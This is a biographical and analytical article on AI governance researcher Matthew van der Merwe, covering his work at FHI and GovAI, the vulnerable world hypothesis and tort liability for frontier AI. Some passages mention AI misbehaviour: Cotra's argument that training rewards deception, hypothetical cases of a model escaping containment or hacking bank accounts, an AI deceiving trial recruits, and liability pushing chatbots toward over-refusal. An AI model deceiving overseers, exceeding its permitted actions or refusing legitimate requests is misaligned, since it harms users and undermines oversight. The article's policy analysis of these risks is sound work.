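# Matthew van der Merwe: from the Future of Humanity Institute to the Centre for the Governance of AI

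## Who is Matthew van der Merwe, and what posts has he held?

Matthew van der Merwe is a Research Fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit organisation that advises governments and technology companies on the risks of artificial intelligence. He studies how people might misuse AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, or to attack computer systems. Before GovAI he worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford University that closed in 2024. He has a philosophy degree from Cambridge and has also worked as an analyst of cement companies.

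Nearly all of this comes from four sentences on his GovAI staff page, *Matthew van der Merwe*. GovAI describes his work there as threat modelling, which means setting out who might cause a given harm, how, and what stands in their way. The page has no dates and no title for his time at FHI. Lawfare, an American legal and national-security publication, lists him as a "Research Affiliate" at GovAI in *Matthew van der Merwe*, its author note for an essay he co-wrote in May 2024. GovAI's *Team*, a staff list with a 2026 copyright line, gives his title as Research Fellow.

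| Date | Post or degree | Institution | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| No date public | Philosophy degree | University of Cambridge | GovAI |
| No date public | Equities analyst, cement companies | Employer not public | GovAI |
| No date public | Title not public | FHI, University of Oxford | GovAI |
| May 2024 | Research Affiliate | GovAI | Lawfare |
| 2026 | Research Fellow | GovAI | GovAI |

### Cambridge and the cement industry

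GovAI's current page lists his degree as an MA in Philosophy, while another version of his GovAI biography lists a BA. Cambridge allows holders of its BA to take the title of MA about six years after they first arrive, with no further study or examination, and its taught master's degree in philosophy is an MPhil. He therefore probably completed the undergraduate course and later took the MA.

An equities analyst studies publicly traded companies and judges what their shares are worth. GovAI doesn't name his employer or give the years he worked there. Its wording indicates that the job came before FHI, but he may have done something else between Cambridge and the cement industry, or between that job and Oxford.

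### What the Future of Humanity Institute studied

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 as a three-year project. The philanthropist James Martin funded it through a gift to Oxford of more than £70 million, then the largest in the university's history. According to Asterisk's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, a small part of the gift paid for Bostrom's group. The fullest account of the next nineteen years is *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* by Sandberg (2024), a long-serving member, who warns that it is partial and incomplete.

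FHI began with three salaried researchers besides its director. Its first large project, with European Union money, studied the ethics of human enhancement, such as drugs that improve memory or attention. FHI then spent more of its time on global catastrophes and, from about 2010, on AI. Sandberg says the work on AI grew out of a book on existential risk that Bostrom started in 2009, in which the chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*, a 2014 bestseller. Larger grants followed, the biggest being £13.3 million from the American funder Open Philanthropy in 2018. Just before the pandemic, FHI had around 40 staff, with teams on AI safety, AI governance and biological risk.

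Existential risks, which threaten human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential, were a core topic throughout. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow would count even if everyone survived it, while a war that killed hundreds of millions would not, provided that civilisation recovered. To help measure such risks, three FHI researchers used fossil evidence to put an upper limit on how often natural hazards could wipe out humanity. Sandberg regards the result as strong support for the view that human activity is now the greater danger.

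Much of this work drew on longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Its reasoning is that a person's welfare matters equally whenever that person lives, and that far more people may live in the future than are alive today. Bostrom had given an early version of the argument in 2003. The universe contains enough resources for an enormous number of good lives, so on any theory that adds up everyone's welfare, each year of delay in using those resources is a loss. Delay loses a small fraction of the total and extinction would lose all of it, so someone who accepts such a theory should put safety ahead of speed. Critics can reject the adding-up, and Sandberg himself mentions the "often troubling implications" of longtermism. Toby Ord, another FHI philosopher, described the view more loosely, in a passage quoted on the EA Forum, as an ethic "especially concerned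 with the impacts of our actions upon the longterm future".

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, it complained of growing administrative obstacles in the Faculty of Philosophy, its home at Oxford. The Faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. This is the institute's account, though Sandberg accepts some of the blame, writing that FHI put too little effort into university politics and several times misjudged how colleagues elsewhere in Oxford would take its messages.

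### His time at FHI

Van der Merwe's years at the institute have to be pieced together from his collaborations. On 4 March 2020, matthew.vandermerwe (2020) announced Ord's book on existential risk in *Toby Ord’s ‘The Precipice’ is published!*, a post on a forum of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good. He wrote that he had worked on the book with Ord for 18 months, which puts the start at about September 2018. The forum account is his, because Giving What We Can, an organisation that Ord founded, quoted the announcement under his full name and described him as someone "who helped with the book".

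The announcement, *Toby Ord’s ‘The Precipice’ is published!*, also summarizes the book and defines existential risks as those "that threaten to destroy humanity's longterm potential". According to the summary, several moral outlooks support guarding against them. So a reader could share the concern without being a longtermist, if only because a catastrophe on that scale would kill people alive now.

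Eleven months later, he and FHI's founder, Bostrom, co-wrote *How vulnerable is the world?*, an essay for the magazine Aeon about inventions that could destroy civilisation. Longform's *Aeon*, an index of magazine articles, dates the essay to February 2021.

He was therefore working with two of FHI's senior philosophers at various points between late 2018 and early 2021, but this does not establish a date of employment. The forum post does not name an employer, and he could have helped with a book under several arrangements. If the Faculty of Philosophy employed him, he probably joined before the hiring freeze took effect in 2020. It is harder to guess when he left. Sandberg reports that FHI lost many of its junior researchers because of the freeze, but no source lists van der Merwe among them.

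Sandberg's history does not mention van der Merwe, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem. The history covers the work of a few dozen people by name and does not attempt to list all staff. FHI also regularly hosted interns, summer fellows and visitors. It hired staff on contracts of two or three years and, by Sandberg's estimate, extended only about 30% of them. FHI lost the ability to update its website in 2022, so the site would be a poor guide to who worked there in its last two years.

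### How GovAI grew out of FHI

GovAI started as a team within FHI. Allan Dafoe, a scholar of international politics, came to Oxford in 2017 to set up what FHI called the Governance of AI Program. According to Sandberg, the reasoning was that a technical solution to AI safety might not be enough, because getting companies and states to use it was a separate set of problems.

GovAI dates its founding to 2018 and counts the Oxford programme as one of its two predecessors, along with a Yale group that began in 2016. This explains why some accounts begin in 2017 and others in 2018. The title page of the new centre's research agenda, *AI Governance* (Dafoe, August 2018), lists the Centre for the Governance of AI above FHI and Oxford. In its annual report for 2019, GovAI still called itself fortunate to be part of FHI, so it was one of the institute's teams when van der Merwe announced Ord's book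 in March 2020.

GovAI became FHI's largest team, and in 2021 it left the university. Sandberg attributes the move to restrictions imposed by the Faculty of Philosophy's administration. He reports that FHI staff once had to read and write 308 emails to get a small grant into the institute's account, after the funder and the university had already approved it. Outside Oxford, GovAI could hire and raise money on its own terms, while FHI could do neither. GovAI is now an American non-profit with a British subsidiary.

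The two organisations continued to share people. Ben Garfinkel, GovAI's executive director, was at FHI when the governance programme began. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, once FHI's administrator, sits on GovAI's board, and Eric Drexler, who joined FHI in 2011, is an affiliate. In 2022, a year after the split, GovAI published Ord's study of the development of the atomic bomb. Because GovAI is an offshoot of FHI, moving there from FHI is much less of a break than a change of employer usually is.

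The range of subjects narrowed, though. FHI's researchers wrote about extraterrestrial life, moral uncertainty and the possible rights of digital minds. GovAI focuses on security threats from general-purpose AI. It studies how developers should decide what to build and release, how governments should regulate them, what states can agree on, and how access to computing power affects the outcome.

Much of that work concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. GovAI has similarly defined it as systems that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced systems". Both definitions are relative, so a model stops counting as frontier AI when other models overtake it, even though it can still do everything it could before, including harmful things. A rule for frontier AI would therefore apply to different models from year to year, unless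 its drafters also set an absolute standard.

### From affiliate to fellow

Van der Merwe's first dated title at GovAI is from May 2024, within weeks of FHI's closure. The Lawfare note gives only his position when the essay was published, so it doesn't show that he moved to GovAI when FHI closed. He may have left FHI years earlier, and he may already have been a GovAI affiliate for some time.

"Research Affiliate" does not necessarily mean a job either. GovAI's 2026 team page lists affiliates separately from staff, and most of them have their main post elsewhere, for instance at Google DeepMind, the research organisation RAND or a university. If GovAI used the term the same way in 2024, van der Merwe could have had another employer, or none, when he co-wrote the essay. The essay was about tort law, which lets people who suffer harm sue those responsible. One of his two co-authors was Markus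 Anderljung, now GovAI's Principal Researcher.

Van der Merwe is now a Research Fellow at GovAI, which lists Research Fellows among its own staff, below the Senior Research Fellows and above most of the Research Scholars. One version of the 2026 list on GovAI's *Team* page has three Research Fellows, including van der Merwe, and another version adds Zaheed Kara as a fourth. He became a Research Fellow after the Lawfare note of May 2024, but GovAI's pages do not record when.

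## What did he write about existential risk and AI before 2024?

Before 2024, van der Merwe mostly wrote about other people's ideas, often in collaboration with them. In late 2018, he contributed a policy section to an AI newsletter while helping Toby Ord with a book on existential risk. He also worked with Nick Bostrom to adapt one of Bostrom's academic papers into a magazine essay, and co-edited a newsletter about longtermism.

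### The policy section of Import AI

In autumn 2018, several issues of Import AI, a weekly newsletter on AI research by Jack Clark, then at the AI company OpenAI, included a section called "AI Policy with Matthew van der Merwe". The section was already running in issue 113 and still in issue 120, but was absent from issues 117 and 118. According to Clark in *Import AI 120*, van der Merwe had offered to write it and Clark edited it lightly, so the opinions are van der Merwe's, though some of the wording may be Clark's.

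A typical item reports news in a few sentences, and some add a comment on why it matters. In issue 120 he covered the Moral Machine experiment, a survey in which several million people from more than 200 countries responded to dilemmas about self-driving cars, such as whether to endanger one pedestrian or two passengers. Their strongest preferences were for saving the young over the old, humans over animals, and more lives over fewer. Van der Merwe doubted that machine ethics should mirror popular opinion, or that surveys like this would still work for the wider range of decisions that people may hand to AI. He also thought the alternatives were difficult, because the public would not have consented to them and might turn against the technology.

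He was just as doubtful about political scientist Michael Horowitz's claim that AI could help smaller countries catch up with the United States and China. Horowitz reasoned that military AI is easier to build than traditional hardware such as fighter jets. Van der Merwe replied in issue 113 that the superpowers have the resources and incentives to keep their lead. He thought an AI arms race would be bad for the world because it encourages countries to put capabilities ahead of safety. He was unsure whether a race among many countries would be better than one between two.

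He was cautious about regulation. Pekka Ala-Pietilä, who chaired the European Union's expert group on AI, had argued against ex ante regulation, which requires precautions before any harm occurs. He expected rules to take shape as companies deployed the technology and courts reacted to problems. Van der Merwe agreed that hasty intervention in such a fast-moving field seemed risky, "particularly given Europe's proclivity towards regulation", but he wanted policymakers to be ready to act quickly. When California was considering a bill against bots that pose as humans to influence shoppers or voters, he pointed out that bad actors were unlikely to care whether they broke the law, so technical ways of identifying bots would matter too.

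Fewer items dealt with the safety of future AI systems. He welcomed a scheme from DeepMind, Google's AI research company, that divided safety research into three areas:

- specification, or making a system's behaviour match its operator's intentions
- robustness, or keeping it safe when its surroundings change or someone attacks it
- assurance, or understanding and controlling it while it runs

He added that research on AI capabilities was still several orders of magnitude larger, in both money and people. In issue 119 he summarised an argument by Victoria Krakovna, a DeepMind researcher, that safety work on current systems is useful only if future systems resemble them. By analogy, someone working on the safety of horse-drawn carts could have designed roads that also prevented car collisions, but could not have foreseen air pollution.

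In issue 116, van der Merwe wrote about Open Philanthropy's £13.3 million donation to FHI. He called it a material increase in funding for AI safety, a field that spent about $10 million in total in 2017. The two sums are not directly comparable, because FHI also worked on much besides AI safety. He didn't mention any connection to FHI, perhaps because he had not joined yet, or perhaps because the item was short.

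### His part in The Precipice

Ord is the only author of *The Precipice*. Van der Merwe worked on the book for 18 months and announced it on the forum as matthew.vandermerwe, but he did not say whether his work was research, editing or drafting.

According to van der Merwe's summary of Ord's book, Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 1 in 6. He considers nuclear war and climate change each more dangerous than all natural hazards combined, and emerging technologies more dangerous still. Among the risks from these technologies, he discusses engineered pandemics, AI whose goals conflict with human ones, and a lasting dystopia.

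### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Van der Merwe and Bostrom published the essay "How vulnerable is the world?" in Aeon in February 2021. Its main ideas are Bostrom's, from a 2019 journal paper. The essay is shorter than the paper and leaves out most of the technical definitions, but keeps many of the sentences almost unchanged. There is no public record of which author wrote what.

Both versions compare invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and the rest shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom and van der Merwe think humanity has avoided one through luck rather than care. Nobody can un-invent a technology, so a black ball could not go back into the urn.

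The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. The exact version comes from Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*: if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". By this he means a world with three features, all of which the present one has:

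- **Limited policing.** States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from breaking the law, even in ways that more than 99% of people strongly oppose.
- **Limited global governance.** No reliable mechanism makes countries cooperate, particularly when their vital security interests are at stake.
- **Diverse motives.** Many people and states pursue money, power or comfort, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

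Bostrom counts an event as devastation if it is at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade. In 2019, 15% of the population was more than a billion people. Humanity could still recover from such a loss, so the hypothesis could be true even if no technology posed an existential risk. Bostrom chose this threshold because he wanted to know when the danger would justify drastic political change, and he thought a catastrophe well short of extinction could be enough.

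Bostrom and van der Merwe illustrate the idea with three imaginary scenarios. In "easy nukes", anyone can make a nuclear bomb at the kitchen sink from glass, metal and a battery. Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers the method. Explaining the danger to his colleagues would spread the secret, but if he keeps quiet they may discover it themselves. The American government bans nuclear physics outside its own laboratories, but the secret leaks, or foreign scientists find it independently. Confiscating glass and batteries also fails, because pieces remain everywhere. In the optimistic version, the survivors live under strict surveillance and without electricity.

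Reducing the number of people who would use such a weapon helps less than one might expect, since a single user may be enough. If 1,000 people each had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 99.996%. Halving their number would only lower it to about 99.3%.

In the "safe first strike" scenario, two rival powers can each destroy the other before it can respond, so either might attack merely out of fear that the other was about to, even if neither is fanatical. During the Cold War, both superpowers could retaliate with weapons that would survive an attack, which reduced the incentive to strike first. In "worse global warming", greenhouse gas emissions heat the planet by perhaps 20°C, rather than the 3 to 4.5°C that the authors expected by 2100. Huge numbers of drivers and electricity users each add a tiny amount of harm, without anyone doing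 anything drastic.

Bostrom and van der Merwe reject a halt to all technological development as unrealistic and a catastrophe in its own right, and they think it would be very difficult to change human motives. That leaves much stronger policing and global governance as ways to protect civilisation. If nuclear weapons were easy to make, states would have to watch everyone closely enough to catch a single person preparing an attack. Bostrom and van der Merwe imagine people wearing a device round their necks, which they give the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". Its cameras and microphones feed computers that look for suspicious behaviour, and officers can send a drone or a response unit to investigate.

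If a weapon made a first strike safe, policing individuals would not prevent one, because the danger would come from states. The remedy is a world order in which a single decision-making entity forbids all states to use the weapon. That entity could be a world government, a dominant state or a very robust system of cooperation. A biological weapon that let one person kill billions would call for both policing and this kind of world order. One country without surveillance would leave everyone exposed, so some global institution would have to make every country comply.

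Bostrom and van der Merwe also doubt that the world can wait until a black ball appears. In their example, a blogger describes the destructive use of a new synthetic biology technique two days after the scientific paper on it, whereas a surveillance system would take many years to build. International cooperation is also slow, and states have only partly disarmed after more than half a century. In the meantime, Bostrom and van der Merwe recommend narrower steps. Governments could give the Biological Weapons Convention more money and the power to verify compliance, and restrict DNA synthesis machines to a small number of closely monitored providers.

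The authors acknowledge that remedies on this scale could lead to tyranny. They write that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and help an intolerant majority impose its views, and that global governance would create a single point of failure. But the same powers, they add, might also reduce crime and prevent wars between states, and safeguards could limit abuse, for instance by requiring several independent parties to approve surveillance. They "offer no judgment" on whether the benefits outweigh the risks. They also leave open whether the hypothesis is true, though they think it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

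This is a weak answer to the worry about tyranny. The benefits they list would not make tyranny less likely, and they do not estimate how well the safeguards would work. A permanent tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe, while a disaster just above Bostrom's threshold need not be, so the remedy could do more lasting damage than the disaster it is meant to prevent. Someone who accepts the hypothesis still has to compare the two dangers, and the essay provides no method for doing so.

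Michael Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, later responded to Bostrom's paper rather than to the essay. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) proposes a rough opposite, the "Friendly World Hypothesis", which holds that technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilisation near-inevitable, even if the world remains semi-anarchic. He had implicitly believed this for most of his life but now takes Bostrom's hypothesis seriously.

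One of his reasons is that a danger can remain invisible until scientists understand it. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains. Carbon dioxide suppresses most fires, so the inhabitants might never have seen one. But once they knew enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and an intense spark, they could set the sand alight, and the fire would draw more oxygen from the carbon dioxide as it spread.

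Nielsen wants a solution that preserves most of the benefits of liberal institutions, including markets and science. Bostrom had proposed slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Nielsen replies that this should not depend on altruism alone, because markets supply too little safety when people can benefit from it without paying. He suggests new financial instruments, and taxes on technologies that harm others, possibly including an "AI danger tax". He does not reject surveillance outright, and sketches a form he calls provably beneficial.

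### Future Matters

In March 2022 van der Merwe and Pablo Stafforini, another contributor to the EA Forum, launched *Future Matters*, a newsletter about longtermism. Each issue summarised recent research and news, and most included an interview with a researcher. They published it on Substack and the EA Forum, in English and Spanish, and as a podcast. A second podcast, *Future Matters Reader*, offered audio versions of most of the writings they had summarised. The newsletter was meant to be monthly, but there were only nine issues, numbered 0 to 8. They announced a pause in the last issue, on 21 March 2023, while they decided what to do with the newsletter.

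The interviews let researchers explain one argument at length. Future Matters #5, for example, includes an interview with Ajeya Cotra, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, about how a company could lose control of an AI model it had trained. Cotra argued that people can reward a model only for what looks to them like good work, so training pushes the model towards deception whenever deceiving them would earn a higher reward than doing the job well.

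The editors sometimes gave their own opinions. The blogger Scott Alexander had worried that "longtermism" was a worse label than "existential risk", because it is easier to interest people in AI that might kill them than in its effects on the distant future. Van der Merwe and Stafforini thought the worry was valid but were not sure it favoured "existential risk", since the definition of that term also refers to humanity's long-term potential. By February 2023 they were calling Future Matters a newsletter about "longtermism and existential risk". In the meantime, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had collapsed amid allegations of fraud. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the largest supporters of longtermist causes. Van der Merwe and Stafforini condemned the fraud unequivocally in *#6*.

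A few items concerned deliberate misuse of technology. Issue 0 of van der Merwe and Stafforini's *Future Matters* covered Rose Hadshar's study of terrorism, in which she found that most attackers do not intend to kill everyone. Issue 8 included a report on preventing the misuse of DNA synthesis. AI took up much more space. The podcast's episode notes list the main research items in issues 2 to 7. The counts below leave out one-line summaries, news and interviews. They count items on digital minds as AI items, as well as those on "the most important century", a series by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy that is largely about AI.

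| Issue | Date | Research items | About AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 May 2022 | 15 | 2 | 13% |
| 3 | 4 July 2022 | 12 | 7 | 58% |
| 4 | 7 August 2022 | 14 | 9 | 64% |
| 5 | 13 September 2022 | 15 | 4 | 27% |
| 6 | 30 December 2022 | 22 | 12 | 55% |
| 7 | 3 February 2023 | 13 | 10 | 77% |

Issue 8 had a different layout. All of its featured research was about AI, as were about 25 of its 39 shorter summaries.

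AI's share of the items rose unevenly between issues 2 and 7. It was already more than half in issue 3 but fell in issue 5, which covered a new book on longtermism, two studies of climate risk, and research on volcanoes and island refuges. The editors could choose only from what other people had published, and a single prolific author could change the proportions. Karnofsky wrote four of the twelve AI items in issue 6 and three of the ten in issue 7. By issue 8 there was also more AI news to discuss, including the release of GPT-4 and the strange behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had declared its love for a journalist. Stafforini helped choose the items, so the counts are only a rough guide to van der Merwe's own interests.

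## What did he and his co-authors argue about tort law and frontier AI?

In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung argued that the threat of lawsuits from people harmed by AI can make companies more careful but cannot replace regulation. Lawfare published the essay on 24 May 2024, when van der Merwe was a research affiliate at GovAI, Ramakrishnan was an associate professor at Yale Law School, and Anderljung was GovAI's head of policy. There is no public record of who wrote which parts.

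If they had to choose, the authors would probably have preferred ex ante regulation, such as requiring companies to obtain a licence before developing an especially dangerous model. But the United States had little or no such regulation for frontier AI, and Congress might not pass any soon, whereas tort law already applied.

### How tort law applies to AI developers

American tort law comes mostly from judges' decisions, and each state has its own version. Its most general rule is negligence, or liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. A company owes this care to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk, including people who are not its customers. Courts consider earlier cases and expert opinion when deciding what counts as reasonable. They also treat a breach of a safety law, or of the industry's own safety standards, as strong evidence of negligence.

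Under strict liability, a company must pay for harm even if it took all due care. Courts apply this rule to a few abnormally dangerous activities, such as keeping wild animals or storing explosives in a populated area. They consider how large the risk is, how far care can reduce it, and how valuable and how common the activity is. Van der Merwe and his co-authors thought frontier AI development could conceivably qualify, since few firms do it and future models might carry out cyberattacks on their own. But courts rarely extend the rule to new activities, and they seldom hold manufacturers strictly liable for dangerous objects that are no longer in their possession.

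Products liability covers harm from defective products. It mixes strict rules with others that resemble negligence, though lawyers often call it strict, and the mixture varies from state to state. In 2024 there was little case law on whether software counts as a product, and the usual answer was that it doesn't unless it is part of a physical product.

The essay has three imaginary cases. In the first, careless development, researchers testing a new model ask it to write a computer worm, which escapes through a flaw in the company's containment measures and damages property around the world. In the second, autonomous misbehaviour, a user tells a model to make money, and it hacks into bank accounts, which neither the user nor the developer intended or predicted. In the third, intentional misuse, a company releases a model without carefully checking how criminals might use it or adding reasonable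 safeguards. A criminal uses it to make a worm he could not have made otherwise.

The authors thought the developer could plausibly be liable for negligence in all three cases. The third is harder because a criminal's decision comes between the company's mistake and the harm. Courts now tend to excuse the company only if the misuse was unforeseeable. AI companies have acknowledged that serious misuse is possible, so they would struggle to call it unforeseeable. But courts can interpret foreseeability flexibly, and some have protected gun manufacturers even from claims over foreseeable shootings. States could disagree about AI developers as they have about gun makers.

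### Why regulation might not be enough

Tort law's most obvious use was to fill the gap until Congress acted, but the authors wanted to keep it afterwards too. Regulators have to write rules in advance, and they may understand the technology less well than the companies do. A court can examine a particular accident and decide what care would have been adequate. But this flexibility means a company cannot be sure beforehand what a jury will call reasonable.

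Companies would also find it harder to influence many courts in different states than a single agency. The authors admitted that rich companies might still manage it, and that industries have long lobbied legislatures to restrict tort claims.

Lawsuits can also strengthen regulation. Damages add to the cost of breaking a safety rule, which helps most when regulators would have trouble noticing the breach. Obeying the rules does not normally protect a company from liability, so companies have a reason to do more than the rules require. For example, a court might find a company negligent for omitting a precaution that most of its competitors take.

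### What lawsuits cannot do

A victim first has to connect the harm to a developer. Someone whose bank details are stolen may never learn that AI was involved, let alone which model. Several other companies may also have modified the model or helped to deliver it.

A company also cannot pay more than it has. In an invented example, a firm worth $50 billion has a 0.1% chance of causing $500 billion of harm. The expected harm is 0.1% of $500 billion, or $500 million. But the firm can lose no more than $50 billion, so its expected liability is at most $50 million. A $200 million precaution that removed the risk would leave society $300 million better off and the firm at least $150 million worse off. A firm that cared only about money would not take the precaution, but a regulator could require it. Judges may make the problem worse, because they sometimes limit liability they regard as enormous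 or indeterminate.

Other harms are very poorly suited to lawsuits. Interference in an election can damage a whole country without injuring anyone or destroying any property. It is also harder to organise a case when a harm affects many people in many places.

Court cases can also take years or even decades to reach a final judgment, and the parties settle most viable claims before then, so judges get few chances to clarify the law. In the meantime, how much liability deters companies depends on their own estimates of risk. The company that most underestimates the danger of its model may be the keenest to release it, and the threat of a lawsuit will restrain that company least.

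Negligence law may even discourage companies from looking for risks. If a company tests its model and records a danger, a plaintiff can later use the record to show that the company knew. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggested that legislatures could require companies to investigate, or count an investigation as evidence of care. Legislatures could also apply strict liability to some risks, so that plaintiffs would not need to prove negligence.

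The authors concluded that tort law can complement regulation but not adequately replace it. They also wanted more research on compulsory liability insurance. Insurers could charge careless companies more, but they usually cap what they will pay, and they may be unable to price an unprecedented catastrophe.

They warned against a broad liability shield like Section 230, the 1996 law that protects online platforms from liability for content they host. They were also wary of a conditional shield, which would protect only companies that followed certain rules, because it would weaken the incentive to go beyond those rules while AI safety is still poorly understood.

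### Weil's case for putting tort law first

The legal scholar Gabriel Weil replied in Lawfare that August with *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024), arguing that liability should be the main tool for governing AI, with other policies filling the gaps. He reasoned that AI companies create risks for other people, and that liability makes the companies bear the cost. For climate change he would prefer a tax, because a tonne of carbon dioxide is easy to measure but a particular disaster is hard to trace to it. With AI, he expects the risks to be hard to measure in advance and the harms to be easier to trace.

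Weil also preferred strict liability to negligence. A company can avoid a finding of negligence by taking well-established precautions, but under strict liability it gains from inventing better ones. He thought this mattered because nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI safe, so a regulator could not simply write down the right rules.

He agreed that existing law cannot deter harms larger than a company's assets. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil (2024) had already proposed addressing this with punitive damages, which a defendant pays on top of compensation. Courts would award them after a near miss, an accident that could easily have been a catastrophe.

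In Weil's example, an AI system recruits people for a risky drug trial by deceiving and coercing them. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected loss of $2 billion. Each participant would receive $20 million in punitive damages, so that the company pays for the whole expected loss.

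However, a company pays these damages only if a near miss occurs, and Weil's figures do not account for the chance that none will. In the earlier illustration, the $50 billion firm already bears up to $50 million of the $500 million expected harm, leaving $450 million for punitive damages to cover. If a near miss had a 10% chance of happening, this would require damages of $4.5 billion, which the firm could afford. If the chance were only 0.5%, the damages would have to be $90 billion, more than the firm is worth. The proposal would work fully in this case only if a near miss were at least nine times as likely as the catastrophe.

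Weil accepts that his approach works badly if near misses are unlikely, or if the cheapest ways to prevent small accidents do little to prevent large ones, but he sees no strong reason to expect either. The approach also faces legal obstacles, because American courts usually reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness and are reluctant to award many times the compensation, as in his example, where the multiple is 200. A jury would also have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that did not happen. Weil replies that regulators need similar estimates and have less evidence, because they act before anything has gone wrong.

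Weil's answers to the other objections rely heavily on legislation. To get around slow courts, legislatures could announce the liability rules in advance. To restrain overconfident companies, they could require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A company that could neither find affordable insurance nor raise enough money to insure itself could not deploy the model. Weil calls this "a bit of a hybrid", and it resembles a licensing regime with insurers in place of officials. He concedes that tort law cannot deal with election interference, and that some direct regulation may be necessary for open-source models and for defence against hacking by foreign states.

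Weil also objected to using the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits the liability of nuclear power companies, as a model for AI. Van der Merwe and his co-authors had mentioned it only as an example of legislation that changes liability rules. The two sides are closer than Weil's title suggests, since both want new legislation and some regulation. They differ mainly over whether regulators could know enough to set good rules, and whether courts could make companies pay for disasters that have not happened.

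### Ramakrishnan's later defence of negligence

Ramakrishnan returned to the subject alone in 2026. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, published in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, defends negligence as the main basis for developers' liability. He thanks dozens of people, including Weil, but neither van der Merwe nor Anderljung, so the article doesn't show what his former co-authors now think.

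His main objection to strict liability is that it makes developers pay for all the harm their models cause, though they receive only part of the benefit. Suppose people ask a chatbot about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer had to pay whenever someone used the answer for self-harm, it might train the chatbot to refuse too often. Weil had proposed subsidies to reward the benefits of AI, but Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change the incentive to refuse that question.

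He also argues that negligence works better when a catastrophe would bankrupt the developer. Under strict liability, the firm loses everything whether or not it was careful, but under negligence, extra precautions might persuade a jury to excuse it. In one of his examples, a firm with $5 billion in assets has a 2% chance of causing $200 billion of harm if it takes no precautions. The last two columns below follow from his figures.

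| Safety regime | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Firm's maximum expected liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

Under strict liability, the firm would choose the basic regime, which costs it $60 million including expected damages. Under negligence, the advanced regime would be cheaper, at $50 million, if it guaranteed a finding of reasonable care. The comprehensive regime is best for society, but it would cost the firm $200 million even if it removed all liability. Ramakrishnan says negligence gives the firm a significant incentive to adopt either of the stronger regimes, but on these numbers the incentive is too small for the comprehensive one. This supports the earlier essay's view that very large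 risks need regulation.

In 2024, Ramakrishnan and his co-authors listed strict liability as a possible remedy for the incentive not to look for risks, but he has since become more sceptical of it. A developer that publishes its model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, keeps no record of how people use it, so victims of a cyberattack may be unable to prove which model the attacker used. This gives the developer a reason to choose the riskier kind of release. Under negligence, that choice could itself count against the developer, but strict liability has no equivalent way to offset the incentive.

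Weil has since argued that negligence law cannot help when no known precaution would have prevented the harm. Ramakrishnan answers that releasing the model at all can be negligent, just as a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use.

He and his co-authors want courts to change negligence law in two ways. If a chatbot encouraged a child to commit suicide, a jury could infer negligence from that behaviour alone. Developers would also owe a duty of care in some cases of financial or emotional harm where the law now offers no remedy, such as fraud by an AI sales agent.

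Even with these changes, Ramakrishnan considers regulation "urgently required". He calls liability alone inadequate and in some respects perverse, because lawsuits discourage AI companies from investigating risks that society relies on them to discover. This is a stronger case for regulation than the one in the 2024 essay.

### Courts and legislatures since 2024

In May 2025 a federal court in Florida considered *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide. The court treated the Character.AI app as a product for claims about defects in the app, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions within it. This distinction may be hard to draw when the alleged defect is a tendency to say harmful things. The law firm Morrison Foerster quotes the order in *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*.

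The ruling let the case continue without deciding that the app was defective. According to the National Law Review, the court later refused to certify an appeal, and by January 2026 the parties had agreed to settle. The ruling could also affect how Section 230 applies to chatbots. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* suggests that companies may find it harder to claim its protection if courts regard their chatbots as products, though the Florida court did not address the point.

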